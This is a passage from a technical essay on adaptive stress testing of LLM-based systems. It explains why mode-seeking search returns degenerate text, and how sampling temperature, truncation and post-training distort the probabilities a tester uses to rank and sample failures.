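Even if a tester could correct a language model's scores for wording, length and reporting bias, AST would still pick the highest-scoring text among those that cause a failure. A model's highest-scoring text is often very different from the text it normally produces.

### The most likely sequence and the usual one

A coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows how this can happen even when every probability is correct. Over 100 flips, the most likely sequence is 100 heads. Any particular sequence with 60 heads is about 11 million times less likely, because it has 40 tails and each one divides the probability by 1.5. Yet about 8% of runs have exactly 60 heads, while 100 heads will almost certainly never occur, because there are about 1.4 × 10<sup>28</sup> sequences with 60 heads and only one with 100.

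The most probable outcome of a distribution is its mode. The sequences with roughly 60 heads are typical outcomes. Each is extremely improbable, but together they make up nearly all the probability.

Aboulalaâ (2026) remarks in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that a high probability means that a text is typical, not that it is correct. The warning about correctness is fair, but the coin example shows that the most probable sequences can be atypical.

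### Empty translations and endless loops

The clearest early measurements came from machine translation. Translation programs usually use beam search, which builds a translation one token at a time and keeps a fixed number of the best partial versions at each step. It can miss the most probable translation if that translation begins with improbable tokens. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used an exact search instead. Adding a token always lowers a text's total log-probability, so this search could drop any partial translation that already scored below the best complete one found so far.

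Exact search for a translation model's most probable German output returned an empty translation for 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences. Beam search, which kept ten partial translations at a time, missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and its output was far better as a result. Beam search scored 30.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, and exact search scored 2.1.

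Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put much of the blame on the search for the mode rather than on the model. They drew 1,000 translations of each sentence from models that translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali. On text like the training data, the samples largely matched human translations in length and vocabulary, while beam search usually produced shorter translations. In each test, at most a third of the sentences had an empty translation among their 1,000 samples, and those sentences had only about one each. The samples did not include beam search's output for more than half of the German-English news sentences and more than 90% of the Sinhala and Nepali test sentences. Eikema and Aziz conclude that the mode of such a spread-out distribution is "essentially arbitrary".

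Open-ended writing has a different problem, which is repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had a version of GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Repetitive passages |
|---|---|---|
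| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Beam search (16 partial versions) | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |

The beam-search text was about eight times as likely per token as human writing. Each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next one, so loops keep going. When beam search kept 64 or more partial versions, it stopped immediately after the opening, a result much like the empty translations.

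Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the gap is a property of human language, because people avoid stating the obvious and so their writing seldom stays highly predictable for long. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues instead attribute it to the training objective in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019). They report that this objective leads models to give too much probability to repeats and frequent words, and that a modified objective reduced repetition without worsening perplexity.

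### Why a perfect model can have a bad mode

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that better training might not be enough. Suppose there are *N* equally likely good texts, but a fraction *ε* of the training examples come from a set of *K* equally likely bad ones. A perfect model gives each good text a probability of (1 − *ε*)/*N* and each bad text *ε*/*K*. A bad text is therefore the mode whenever

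$$\varepsilon > \frac{K}{N + K}$$

If a short sentence has 20 good translations and there are 10 bad texts, a third of the data would have to be bad before a bad text became the most likely output. If there are 2<sup>100</sup> good ways to write a scientific abstract and still 10 bad texts, a fraction of about 8 × 10<sup>−30</sup> is enough. Bad texts can therefore be extremely rare in the data and still be the most likely outputs, as long as there are few different ones, as with the empty text, which is a single output.

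Training also puts very little pressure on a model to remove such errors. Giving an empty reply a probability of one in a billion raises the training loss by only about a billionth of a nat per text. But that reply's log-probability is −20.7 nats, which is still higher than the −40 nats of a 20-token notice at −2 nats per token.

Yoshida and colleagues ran an exact search for the most likely output of LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, on each of 1,000 instruction prompts. That output was empty for 70.7% of the prompts. It was empty for 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. Alpaca's most likely output was a placeholder meaning "no output" for 46 prompts, and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt. When LLaMA's most likely output was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a fact with a single answer.

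Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, found the same pattern in the much narrower task of producing grammatical forms, such as the German plural "Brüder" from "Bruder". Almost every input in this task has one right answer. Across 90 languages, the mode of their Transformer model was never empty. They also suggest that too little training data contributes to bad modes. For Zarma, which had only 56 training examples, another type of model had an empty mode for 81% of the test words.

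Good texts may be not much less likely than the empty one. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable translation of a given length and found that the results were nearly always fluent and relevant when the length was sufficient. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the empty translation scored −7.91 nats. The best 12-token translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", scored −9.60, so it was only about five times less likely. The search took too much computation for outputs longer than 12 tokens, so this is good evidence for short notices but much weaker evidence for whole scenarios.

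### Evidence from newer models

These problems persist in newer systems. *Beyond Tokens*, a 2026 survey of decoding methods, describes beam search as prone to repetition and poorly suited to open-ended writing.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested whether likelier answers are more often correct, using models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families on six benchmarks. Within a benchmark, more probable answers were usually more likely to be correct. But changing the search to produce more probable answers didn't reliably improve accuracy. Among repeated answers to the same prompt, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero, except on one set of mathematics problems. AST similarly compares different texts in the same state. This evidence is indirect, though, because correctness is not the same as plausibility.

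A more thorough search can even make the results worse. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) point out in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* that a search over noisy scores tends to pick candidates whose scores are too high by chance, and that this bias grows with the number of candidates. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models on 5,975 questions and found that widening a beam search guided by perplexity did not help at any width, although widening did help with a different scorer.

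The newer studies don't settle what the exact mode of a frontier model looks like, because they used much smaller models and approximate searches.

### Calm weather and the smallest sufficient push

The most likely sequence under a Gaussian disturbance model is untypical too. Over 100 steps, the most likely wind is zero at every step, but the chance that 100 independent gusts all stay within 0.1 standard deviations of zero is about 10<sup>−110</sup>.

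This does AST little harm because calm weather is a sensible reference point. The most likely failure is the failing path with the smallest sum of squared gusts, which is the smallest disturbance that breaks the system. A gust that doesn't help cause the failure only lowers the score, so the search leaves it out.

The result also resembles the failures that happen by chance. Suppose a flight fails whenever its three gusts add up to at least 4.5. The most likely failure has three gusts of 1.5, and the average gust in a flight that fails by chance is about 1.7.

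A language model's score has no such meaning. Shortening a fire notice raises its total log-likelihood, but it doesn't make the fire any smaller.

### Whether requiring a failure rescues the search

AST returns the mode only if it causes a failure, such as doubling the price of a component, which a blank notice won't do. Failure is therefore a condition on the search, much like the length condition that Yoshida and colleagues used. For LLaMA-7B, they also conditioned on quality, using a classifier during beam search to predict from a partial text whether the finished text would be good. Human raters preferred the resulting text in 55% of comparisons and ordinary beam search in 30.5%. So a condition can make likelihood search useful, at least when it is chosen to exclude bad text.

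The coin example shows when restricting the search to failures is enough to make it return an ordinary one. Suppose a system fails if 100 flips give 50 heads or fewer. The most likely failing sequences have exactly 50 heads, and about four in five of the failures that occur by chance have 48 to 50, so AST would return a fairly ordinary failure. Now suppose the system fails at 70 heads or more. The most likely failing sequence is 100 heads, although about four in five chance failures have 70 to 72. The system fails in roughly 2.5% of runs in both cases, but AST returns an ordinary failure only when the most likely sequence overall, 100 heads, is not a failure.

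Degenerate text may harm the buying agents. A notice that repeats "Order now" twenty times could easily set off a rush, and it scores well because each repetition lowers its likelihood only slightly. Averaging over tokens, as ASTPrompter does, favors loops even more.

Well-written text can cause the same problem. Suppose a supplier's automatic test alert, which always has the same wording, causes one failure in a million, and fire notices spread evenly over 10<sup>12</sup> wordings cause the rest. The test alert is about a million times likelier than any single fire notice, so AST would report it as the most likely failure. The failure condition can't exclude the test alert, because the alert does cause a failure.

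Shaham and Levy (2021), in *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*, offer a possible remedy. Their method discards the least likely tokens at each step and runs an exact search over the rest. This prevents an empty output whenever the model considers an immediate ending unlikely. In English-French translation, the method's best settings scored 40.6 BLEU, against 40.8 for ordinary beam search. The score fell to 27.8 when the method kept enough tokens to cover 90% of the probability at each step, so the pruning has to be severe. Such pruning is a poor fit for stress testing because it may discard unlikely tokens such as the word "fire".

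Short notices with fixed fields are a better option because they leave few ways to describe each event. This brings the task closer to the grammatical forms that Forster and colleagues studied.

### Drawing samples from the failures

A tester can also give up on finding the single most likely failure and draw a sample of failures instead. With *f(x)* again equal to 1 for a disturbance that causes a failure and 0 otherwise, the failure distribution is

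$$p(x \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(x)\, f(x)}{\sum_{x'} p(x')\, f(x')}$$

Sampling from the distribution of failures makes each failing disturbance appear in proportion to its probability. The simplest method is to run the simulator many times and keep the runs that fail. For the coin system that fails at 70 heads or more, 1,000 runs would give about 25 failures, nearly all with 70 to 75 heads. Rarer failures call for importance sampling or the method of Zhao and colleagues. The investigator agents of Li and colleagues already aim at a distribution of almost the same form.

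Sampling largely removes the problem of competing wordings. In the example where fire notices have 1,000 wordings and port delays have one stock phrase, AST returns the port delay, but a sample contains about ten fires for every port delay if both always cause a price run. The tester can count events without first listing their wordings. The test alert would make up only one failure in a million.

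An engineer may still want one example to study. Eikema and Aziz describe choosing a representative one by minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of samples and picks the one most similar, on average, to the others. An empty translation resembles nothing else in the set, so the method doesn't pick it. With 30 samples per sentence, this method scored 28.8 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with human translations, averaged over six test sets. Beam search scored 28.6 and a single random sample 22.4. The same method could pick a representative failure from a sample, given a measure of similarity between scenarios.

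Sampling requires the ratios between failures' probabilities under *p* to be right, which AST does not. Doubling every log-likelihood leaves AST's answer unchanged, but in a sample it would make a failure that should appear three times as often as another appear nine times as often. An error that multiplies every probability by the same factor does not affect the sample. If fires appear in the model's output 50 times too often relative to port delays, they will be overrepresented 50-fold in the sample too. A tester can correct this by weighting each event with its recorded frequency, where a record exists.

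Rare failures may also come disproportionately from a model's worst output. In the GPT-2 experiment, plain samples had nearly twice the perplexity of human writing. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to tens of thousands of unlikely tokens that together receive too much probability. Suppose 1% of sampled notices are incoherent and half of those cause a price run by confusing the agents, while only one in 10,000 coherent notices causes one. About 98% of the sampled failures would then come from incoherent notices that no supplier would send. Newer models probably write fewer incoherent notices, but even if only one notice in 10,000 were incoherent, such notices would cause about a third of the failures.

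## How sampling temperature changes the probabilities

A tester who samples failures instead of searching for the most likely one must still choose how to sample the text. Before sampling, most programs use a temperature to sharpen or flatten the distribution the model learned in training, and many also cut off its tail. Both settings have the largest effect on the probabilities of rare events, which are what a stress test looks for.

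### Raising token probabilities to a power

Let *p(v)* be the probability that the model gives to token *v* as the next token, given the text so far. At temperature *T*, the program draws from

$$q_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. As *T* approaches 0, the program always picks the likeliest token, which is called greedy decoding. As *T* grows, all tokens approach the same probability. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that the entropy of a single draw never falls as the temperature rises. The order of the tokens also stays the same at every temperature.

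How much probability a rare token gains or loses depends on the probabilities of the other tokens. The table shows what happens to a token with a probability of 1%.

| The other 99% | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.01% | 1% | 9.1% |
| Ten equal tokens | 0.1% | 1% | 3.1% |
| 99 equal tokens | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The changes in probability multiply along a path. The next table shows this for three agents in the one-word market who reply "double" in turn. The first replies on a quiet day, the second after one doubled order, and the third after two.

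| Temperature | Quiet day | After one | After two | All three in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0004 | 0.059 | 0.31 | 1 in 130,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.0038 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 in 625 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 1 in 53 |

Going from a temperature of 1 to 0.7, a common setting, makes this run on the market almost ten times rarer.

### One temperature per token or one per text

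The formula works on one token at a time. A tester might expect the same result from raising the probability of each whole text to the power 1/*T* and renormalising, which gives

$$\pi_T(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^{1/T}}$$

Karan and Du (2025) call this a common misconception in *Reasoning with Sampling* and prove that the two distributions differ. They call the whole-text version the power distribution. Suppose a text begins with token A (probability 0.6) or token B (0.4). A has two equally likely continuations, and B has only one.

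| Text | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.5 per token | *T* = 0.5 per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first continuation | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| A, second continuation | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

The probability of a first token is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that begin with it. Per-token temperature squares that sum, so A's weight is (0.3 + 0.3)² = 0.36. Whole-text temperature squares each text's probability before summing, so A's weight is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. B has only one continuation, so its weight is 0.4² = 0.16 either way.

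B is the most likely text at *T* = 1 but the least likely at *T* = 0.5 per token, so an AST search that scores texts with low-temperature per-token probabilities can return a different failure from one that uses the model's original probabilities. Whole-text temperature can't change the ranking by likelihood, because it only divides every total log-probability by *T* and subtracts the same constant from each. In a reward that trades likelihood against other terms, as ASTPrompter's does, dividing by a *T* below 1 has the same effect as giving likelihood a larger weight.

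*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) gives an example in which a model chooses "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door" with probability 0.3 each, and gives irrelevant answers with the remaining 0.1. Lowering the temperature should remove the irrelevant answers and leave the three actions equally likely, but per-token temperature favours the two actions that start with "tap" because they share a first word. If the irrelevant answers are a single text, then at *T* = 0.5 the probability of "close door" falls to about 0.20 and that of each "tap" action rises to about 0.39.

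The two kinds of temperature give the same probabilities when each step is independent of the ones before it, as with independent gusts of wind. They give different probabilities for text, because each token depends on earlier tokens.

### Sampling at a whole-text temperature

Whole-text temperature is hard to apply because its denominator is a sum over all possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>94</sup> texts of 20 tokens. Shih and colleagues avoid the sum by fine-tuning a model on text weighted by its probability under the original model. Ordinary sampling from the new model then approximates the whole-text distribution. On a multiple-choice analogy test, this improved GPT-2's accuracy by 10% over per-token temperature.

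Karan and Du leave the model unchanged. Their sampler writes a text in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, it picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything from there on. It then randomly keeps or rejects the new version, favouring versions with a higher whole-text probability. Ten such rewrites per block require about nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

With an exponent of 4 (*T* = 0.25), the sampler raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, from 49.6% to 74.8% on competition mathematics problems. Sampling with per-token temperature reached 69.0%, which is most of the same gain.

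*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) uses importance weights instead. The method generates many texts in parallel at the per-token temperature and, after each token, multiplies a text's weight by the denominator of the per-token formula. In the example above, the denominator is 0.52 at the first token, then 0.5 after A and 1 after B, so each A text ends with a weight of 0.26 and the B text with 0.52. Multiplying these weights by the per-token probabilities gives 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16, the squares of the original probabilities. On Qwen2.5-7B, this method took 1.6 times as long as ordinary generation, compared with 28 times for Karan and Du's sampler, and the two had about the same accuracy.

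Later tests of the sampler are less encouraging. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, say it needs a lot of computation and is slow to reach its target distribution, because it picks where to rewrite at random although only a few uncertain tokens matter. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reran it on harder competition problems with a 4-billion-parameter base model. It scored 13.75% on 30 problems, compared with 13.33% for greedy decoding, and 10.00% on 90 others, compared with 11.11%. The share of answers that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

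We would expect a method that favours high-probability text to produce repetition. When the exponent 1/*T* is 1, a stress tester gets an ordinary sample of the failures. As the exponent grows, the sample concentrates on the single most likely failure, which is the failure that AST is designed to find. In the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, an exponent of 4 gives a coin that lands heads 84% of the time. If the system fails at 70 or more heads in 100 flips, a typical sampled failure then has about 84 heads, compared with 70 to 75 at an exponent of 1.

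Lowering the whole-text temperature also changes the odds between events. In the earlier example, fires are ten times as likely as port delays at *T* = 1, because the stock phrase for port delays has probability 10<sup>−6</sup> and the 1,000 wordings for fires have probability 10<sup>−8</sup> each. At *T* = 0.5, the stock phrase has a weight of 10<sup>−12</sup> and the fire wordings have a combined weight of 10<sup>−13</sup>, so port delays become ten times as likely as fires. Neither kind of temperature gives a better estimate of how often events happen. Training fits a base model's probabilities at *T* = 1, so any other value needs a separate justification, such as a check against recorded frequencies.

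### Cutting off the tail

Many programs also restrict which tokens they can draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Both then rescale the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. This truncation usually makes ordinary text more coherent.

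In a stress test, the failures may be in the tail. With top-p at 0.7, an agent in the one-word market can't reply "double" on a quiet day, because "normal" has a probability of 0.98 and fills the set by itself. The same is true after one other agent has doubled its order, when "normal" still has a probability of 0.8. A run on the market, which happens once in 625 tries at full sampling, therefore becomes impossible.

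Truncating the proposal distribution breaks importance sampling because the proposal then gives some possible failures zero probability. The weighted estimate leaves out these failures, and nothing in the results shows that they are missing.

Raising the temperature without truncation is a valid way to find more failures. At *T* = 2, the run on the market happens about once in 53 simulations, so 1,000 simulations contain about 19 instead of one or two. Each failure has a weight of 0.0016 ÷ 0.0187, or about 0.085, and 19 × 0.085 ÷ 1,000 recovers the correct rate of about 0.0016. This works well for three one-word replies. Over a long notice, high temperatures produce nonsense and the weights vary too much, so a tester should raise the temperature only for the few tokens that determine the event.

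The order in which a program applies temperature and top-p can also change the probabilities. Suppose it uses *T* = 2 and top-p 0.9. If it truncates first, "normal" at 0.98 is the only reply left on a quiet day. If it applies the temperature first, "normal" falls to 0.875, and "double" stays in the set with a probability of 0.125.

### The generator, the score and the system under test

A stress test can use up to three language models, and each needs a different temperature. In the market of buying agents, one model may write the supplier notices, another may score them, and a third runs the agents.

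| Temperature of | What it affects | Suitable setting |
|---|---|---|
| The generator | Which notices the search tries | Any, without truncation, if the tester corrects with weights |
| The score | Which failure ranks as most likely | 1 for text from the outside world; the running settings for text from a deployed model |
| The system under test | How the agents react | The deployed settings |

The tester should score a supplier's notice with the untempered distribution, because people write the notice and that distribution estimates how people write. A message from another buying agent comes from a program with known settings, so the tester should use those settings instead. For example, if the company runs its agents at *T* = 0.7 with top-p 0.9, the tester should score their messages at the same values, and any message containing a token outside the truncated set has a probability of exactly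 zero.

ASTPrompter, a preprint from January 2025, appears to use different settings for sampling and scoring. Hardy and colleagues report drawing all their samples at a temperature of 0.7 with top-p 0.7, but they mention no temperature for the likelihood term, which suggests that they scored at *T* = 1. If so, a prompt with even one token outside the tested model's top-p set gets a finite score, although the model would never produce that prompt at the sampling settings.

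The mismatch also affects comparisons with human text. Suppose the next token has four options, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Text drawn at *T* = 1 has an average log-perplexity of 1.17 nats per token. At a temperature of 0.7 with top-p 0.7, only the first two options remain. The average falls to 0.86 when still scored at *T* = 1, so the text looks more likely than full samples from the same model. People don't write with a truncated vocabulary, so this could explain part of the gap in perplexity between human-written prompts and model-generated text.

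### Failure rates under repeated sampling

The temperature of the system under test is the easiest of the three to study, because a tester can run the same inputs at several settings and count failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) does this with prompts from a safety benchmark. Despite its name, the method is unrelated to AST. It sends the same prompts many times and estimates how often the model fails, without searching for failures. A reply counts as a failure unless a judge labels it safe and coherent, so gibberish counts as well as harmful answers.

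In a first test on a small model, Gemma 3N E4B, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. A second test used about 90 other prompts and four models at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 0.8. The failure rates barely changed for GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B, and fell from about 8% to about 3% for GPT-OSS-20B as the temperature rose. The four-model comparison does not support the general claim in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), a shorter account of the work, that failure rates increase at higher temperatures.

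The fall for GPT-OSS-20B was probably mostly due to fewer incoherent replies. At temperature 0, 6.1% of its replies were incoherent, and only about 1.7% were harmful or failed to refuse when they should have, so eliminating the second group could not have lowered the rate by five points. Incoherent replies may have been most common at temperature 0 because greedy decoding is prone to loops, though Broadwater does not test this.

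Mattei and Loureiro use a toy model to show that lowering the temperature can raise the entropy of whole texts. The model generates two tokens. The first has two almost equally likely outcomes. The second token is also nearly a coin toss after one of these outcomes, but almost certain after the other. Lowering the temperature from 0.33 to 0.1 makes the outcome followed by the near coin toss more common, and the entropy of the whole text rises slightly, from 1.06 to 1.08 nats. They leave open whether this matters for real language models.

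In Broadwater's study, the choice of prompts affected the failure rate far more than the temperature did. At temperature 0, Gemma 3N E4B failed on 5.5% of replies to the first set of prompts and 19.5% of replies to the second. The study has a single author, covers four models and uses an automated judge, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that raising the temperature will generally make a system fail more often.

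The models were not fully predictable even at temperature 0. Greedy decoding should give the same reply every time, but some prompts failed on only some of 100 repeated runs. For such a model, the formula's probability of 1 for the most likely token is slightly wrong. A search also can't reliably reproduce a run from its seed, so the tester should save every reply.

### Checking and recording the settings

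A model's interface may report log-probabilities from before or after it applies the temperature. A tester can find out which by sending the same prompt at *T* = 1 and *T* = 0.5, with truncation off, and comparing the log-probabilities of the likeliest first tokens. The values stay the same if they come from before the temperature, but if they come from after it, the gap between any two tokens' log-probabilities doubles. For example, "normal" at 0.98 and "double" at 0.02 differ by 3.9 nats at *T* = 1 and would differ by 7.8 at *T* = 0.5. The comparison has to use the first token because the probabilities of later tokens depend on the tokens already drawn.

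Some interfaces report log-probabilities computed after the temperature is applied. Multiplying the gap between two tokens' log-probabilities by *T* recovers the original gap, but recovering the original probabilities requires the values for the whole vocabulary, and an interface may list only the top few. The simplest solution is to score every text in a separate pass at *T* = 1. If the tester can store the full list of log-probabilities at each step, those are enough to compute the probabilities at any other temperature. As Mattei and Loureiro note, this works because the formula gives the same result from log-probabilities as from the model's raw scores.

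In a useful record for the market, the tester might note that a base model drew the event word of each notice at *T* = 2 without truncation and the rest at *T* = 1, that the results were weighted back to *T* = 1, and that the buying agents ran 100 times per notice at their deployment settings of *T* = 0.7 and top-p 0.9. If the company later changes its agents' temperature, the tester can keep the notices and their weights and rerun only the agents.

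## How fine-tuning and post-training change the probabilities

A tester can undo the effect of a sampling temperature by rescoring the text at *T* = 1. Fine-tuning and post-training change the model's weights, so the tester needs the model from before that training to recover the original probabilities. Such training can change the order in which scenarios rank by likelihood as well as rescale their scores.

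### What reward training does to a log-probability

During reinforcement learning, trainers score a model's texts with a reward, often from a second model that predicts which texts people prefer. If the reward were all that counted, the best model would write only the highest-scoring text. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. Trainers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

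$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_x \pi(x)\, r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x) \log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Here *π<sub>0</sub>* is the starting model's distribution over texts, *π* is the new one, *r(x)* is the reward for text *x*, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match.

The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier *λ* for that constraint. *EXACT* (2026) works through the steps. Setting the derivative with respect to the probability of one text to zero gives

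$$r(x) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for log *π(x)* leaves a term in *λ* and *β* that is the same for every text. The constraint fixes that term at −log *Z*, where *Z* is the sum of *π<sub>0</sub>(x)* exp(*r(x)*/*β*) over all texts. The optimum is therefore

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \log \pi^*(x) = \log \pi_0(x) + \frac{r(x)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

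Reward training adds *r*/*β* to each text's log-probability and subtracts a constant. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as one that verifies a mathematical answer.

Suppose a base model assigns a fire notice a log-probability of −60 nats and a port-delay notice −62. The fire notice's reward is 0.5 lower, perhaps because raters disliked alarming messages. With *β* = 0.1, this lowers the fire notice's score by 5 nats relative to the port delay's. If we omit the shared constant and set the port delay's reward to zero, the new scores are −65 and −62. The fire notice was about 7 times as likely as the port delay and is now about 20 times less likely, although the real-world risks of fires and port delays have not changed. An AST search would now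 return the port delay.

Raters' preferences can also sharpen the whole distribution. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the answer with the higher probability under a base model. If the reward includes *α* times the base model's log-probability, the formula raises the base probability to the power 1 + *α*/*β*. This is the whole-text temperature of the previous section, with *T* = 1/(1 + *α*/*β*). When *α* equals *β*, *T* is 0.5, the value at which port delays overtook fires in the example with 1,000 fire wordings. The paper estimates *α* at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, but it uses log-likelihood per token, so a tester can't use those numbers directly in the formula for whole texts.

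### How real training departs from the formula

The formula describes a perfectly optimised model, and training stops well short of that. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, as one way to approximate the optimum. PPO learns from texts the model samples during training. If a fire notice never appears in those texts, its probability changes only as a side effect of what the model learns from others.

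The strength of the penalty may also vary, since trainers often adjust *β* during training to keep the divergence near a target, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Reinforcement learning often follows supervised training, in which case *π<sub>0</sub>* is already a tuned model. So even a tester who knew the reward model could not simply subtract *r*/*β* to recover the base model's score.

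A tester who has both models can measure how much training changed a text's log-probability by subtracting one model's value from the other's, without knowing the reward, *β* or the training algorithm. In the example, the difference is 5 nats larger for the fire notice than for the port delay.

### Three meanings of calibration

Many studies report that post-training damages calibration, but they measure different things.

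| Sense | What should match | A calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in answers | The probability of an answer and how often such answers are right | Is right on 70% of the questions it answers with 70% confidence |
| Next-token frequencies | The probability of a token and how often it comes next in real text | Gives "fire" 30% in contexts where "fire" comes next 30% of the time |
| Event frequencies | The probability of an event and how often it happens | Gives a warehouse fire 0.001 per day if fires happen on one day in 1,000 |

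Estimating a failure rate requires probabilities that match how often events happen in the real world. A model could be perfectly calibrated for next tokens and still overestimate how often fires happen, because text overrepresents them (reporting bias).

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes base models as reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and cites OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report for the finding that post-training hurts calibration even when accuracy improves. One likely cause is the reward. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises research showing that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct.

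Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the result to free-form answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Across models from four families with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, only base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that ordinary training produces this calibration because a miscalibrated model could lower its training loss with a simple adjustment. The argument only works if the model can predict what kind of answer it will give before it starts writing.

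The effect of reinforcement learning on calibration depends on what trainers reward, and base models can be poorly calibrated to begin with. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on mathematics problems. The error was above 0.3 for every base model, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers made the models more overconfident. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), rewarding a model for sycophancy raised the error by only 0.006, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.41). *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used a reward based on the model's own token-level confidence and improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

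All of these studies test whether an answer is right. A supplier's notice has no right answer, so a tester cannot use an error of 0.3 on mathematics to estimate how wrong the score of a fire notice is.

Evidence on next-token frequencies is more directly useful because it concerns the likelihood of text that people wrote. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) measured the loss, or negative log-probability, that base and post-trained models assigned to many kinds of human data. One set contains messages that people sent to chatbots on the comparison site Chatbot Arena, the kind of text a chatbot tester would use as a disturbance. The models received a few other messages before the ones being scored.

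| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.4 | 117 |
| Qwen3 14B | 68.2 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.0 | 77.6 |

For Gemma, post-training lowered the average message's log-probability by about 48 nats. For Llama the drop was under 6 nats, which still makes a message a few hundred times less likely. Across all the free-text sets, the post-trained model had the higher loss in 117 of 144 comparisons and the lower loss in two. This is strong evidence against scoring messages from real users with a post-trained model.

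Sorensen and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted people's choices in surveys and other tasks, which is closer to predicting event frequencies. Post-training made calibration worse on all five tasks for Gemma and Qwen. On the World Values Survey, Gemma's calibration error rose from 0.015 to 0.223. Llama's error fell on four of the five tasks, so a tester should check each model rather than assume the base version is better calibrated.

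### Narrower distributions

If a text states an event's probability, a well-calibrated model should be able to sample the event at that rate. Post-trained models are bad at this. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to flip a coin that lands heads with a probability of 0.005, and the model gave "heads" a probability of 0.678. A tester who wrote "a fire happens on 0.5% of days" into a prompt could get fires in two thirds of the simulations.

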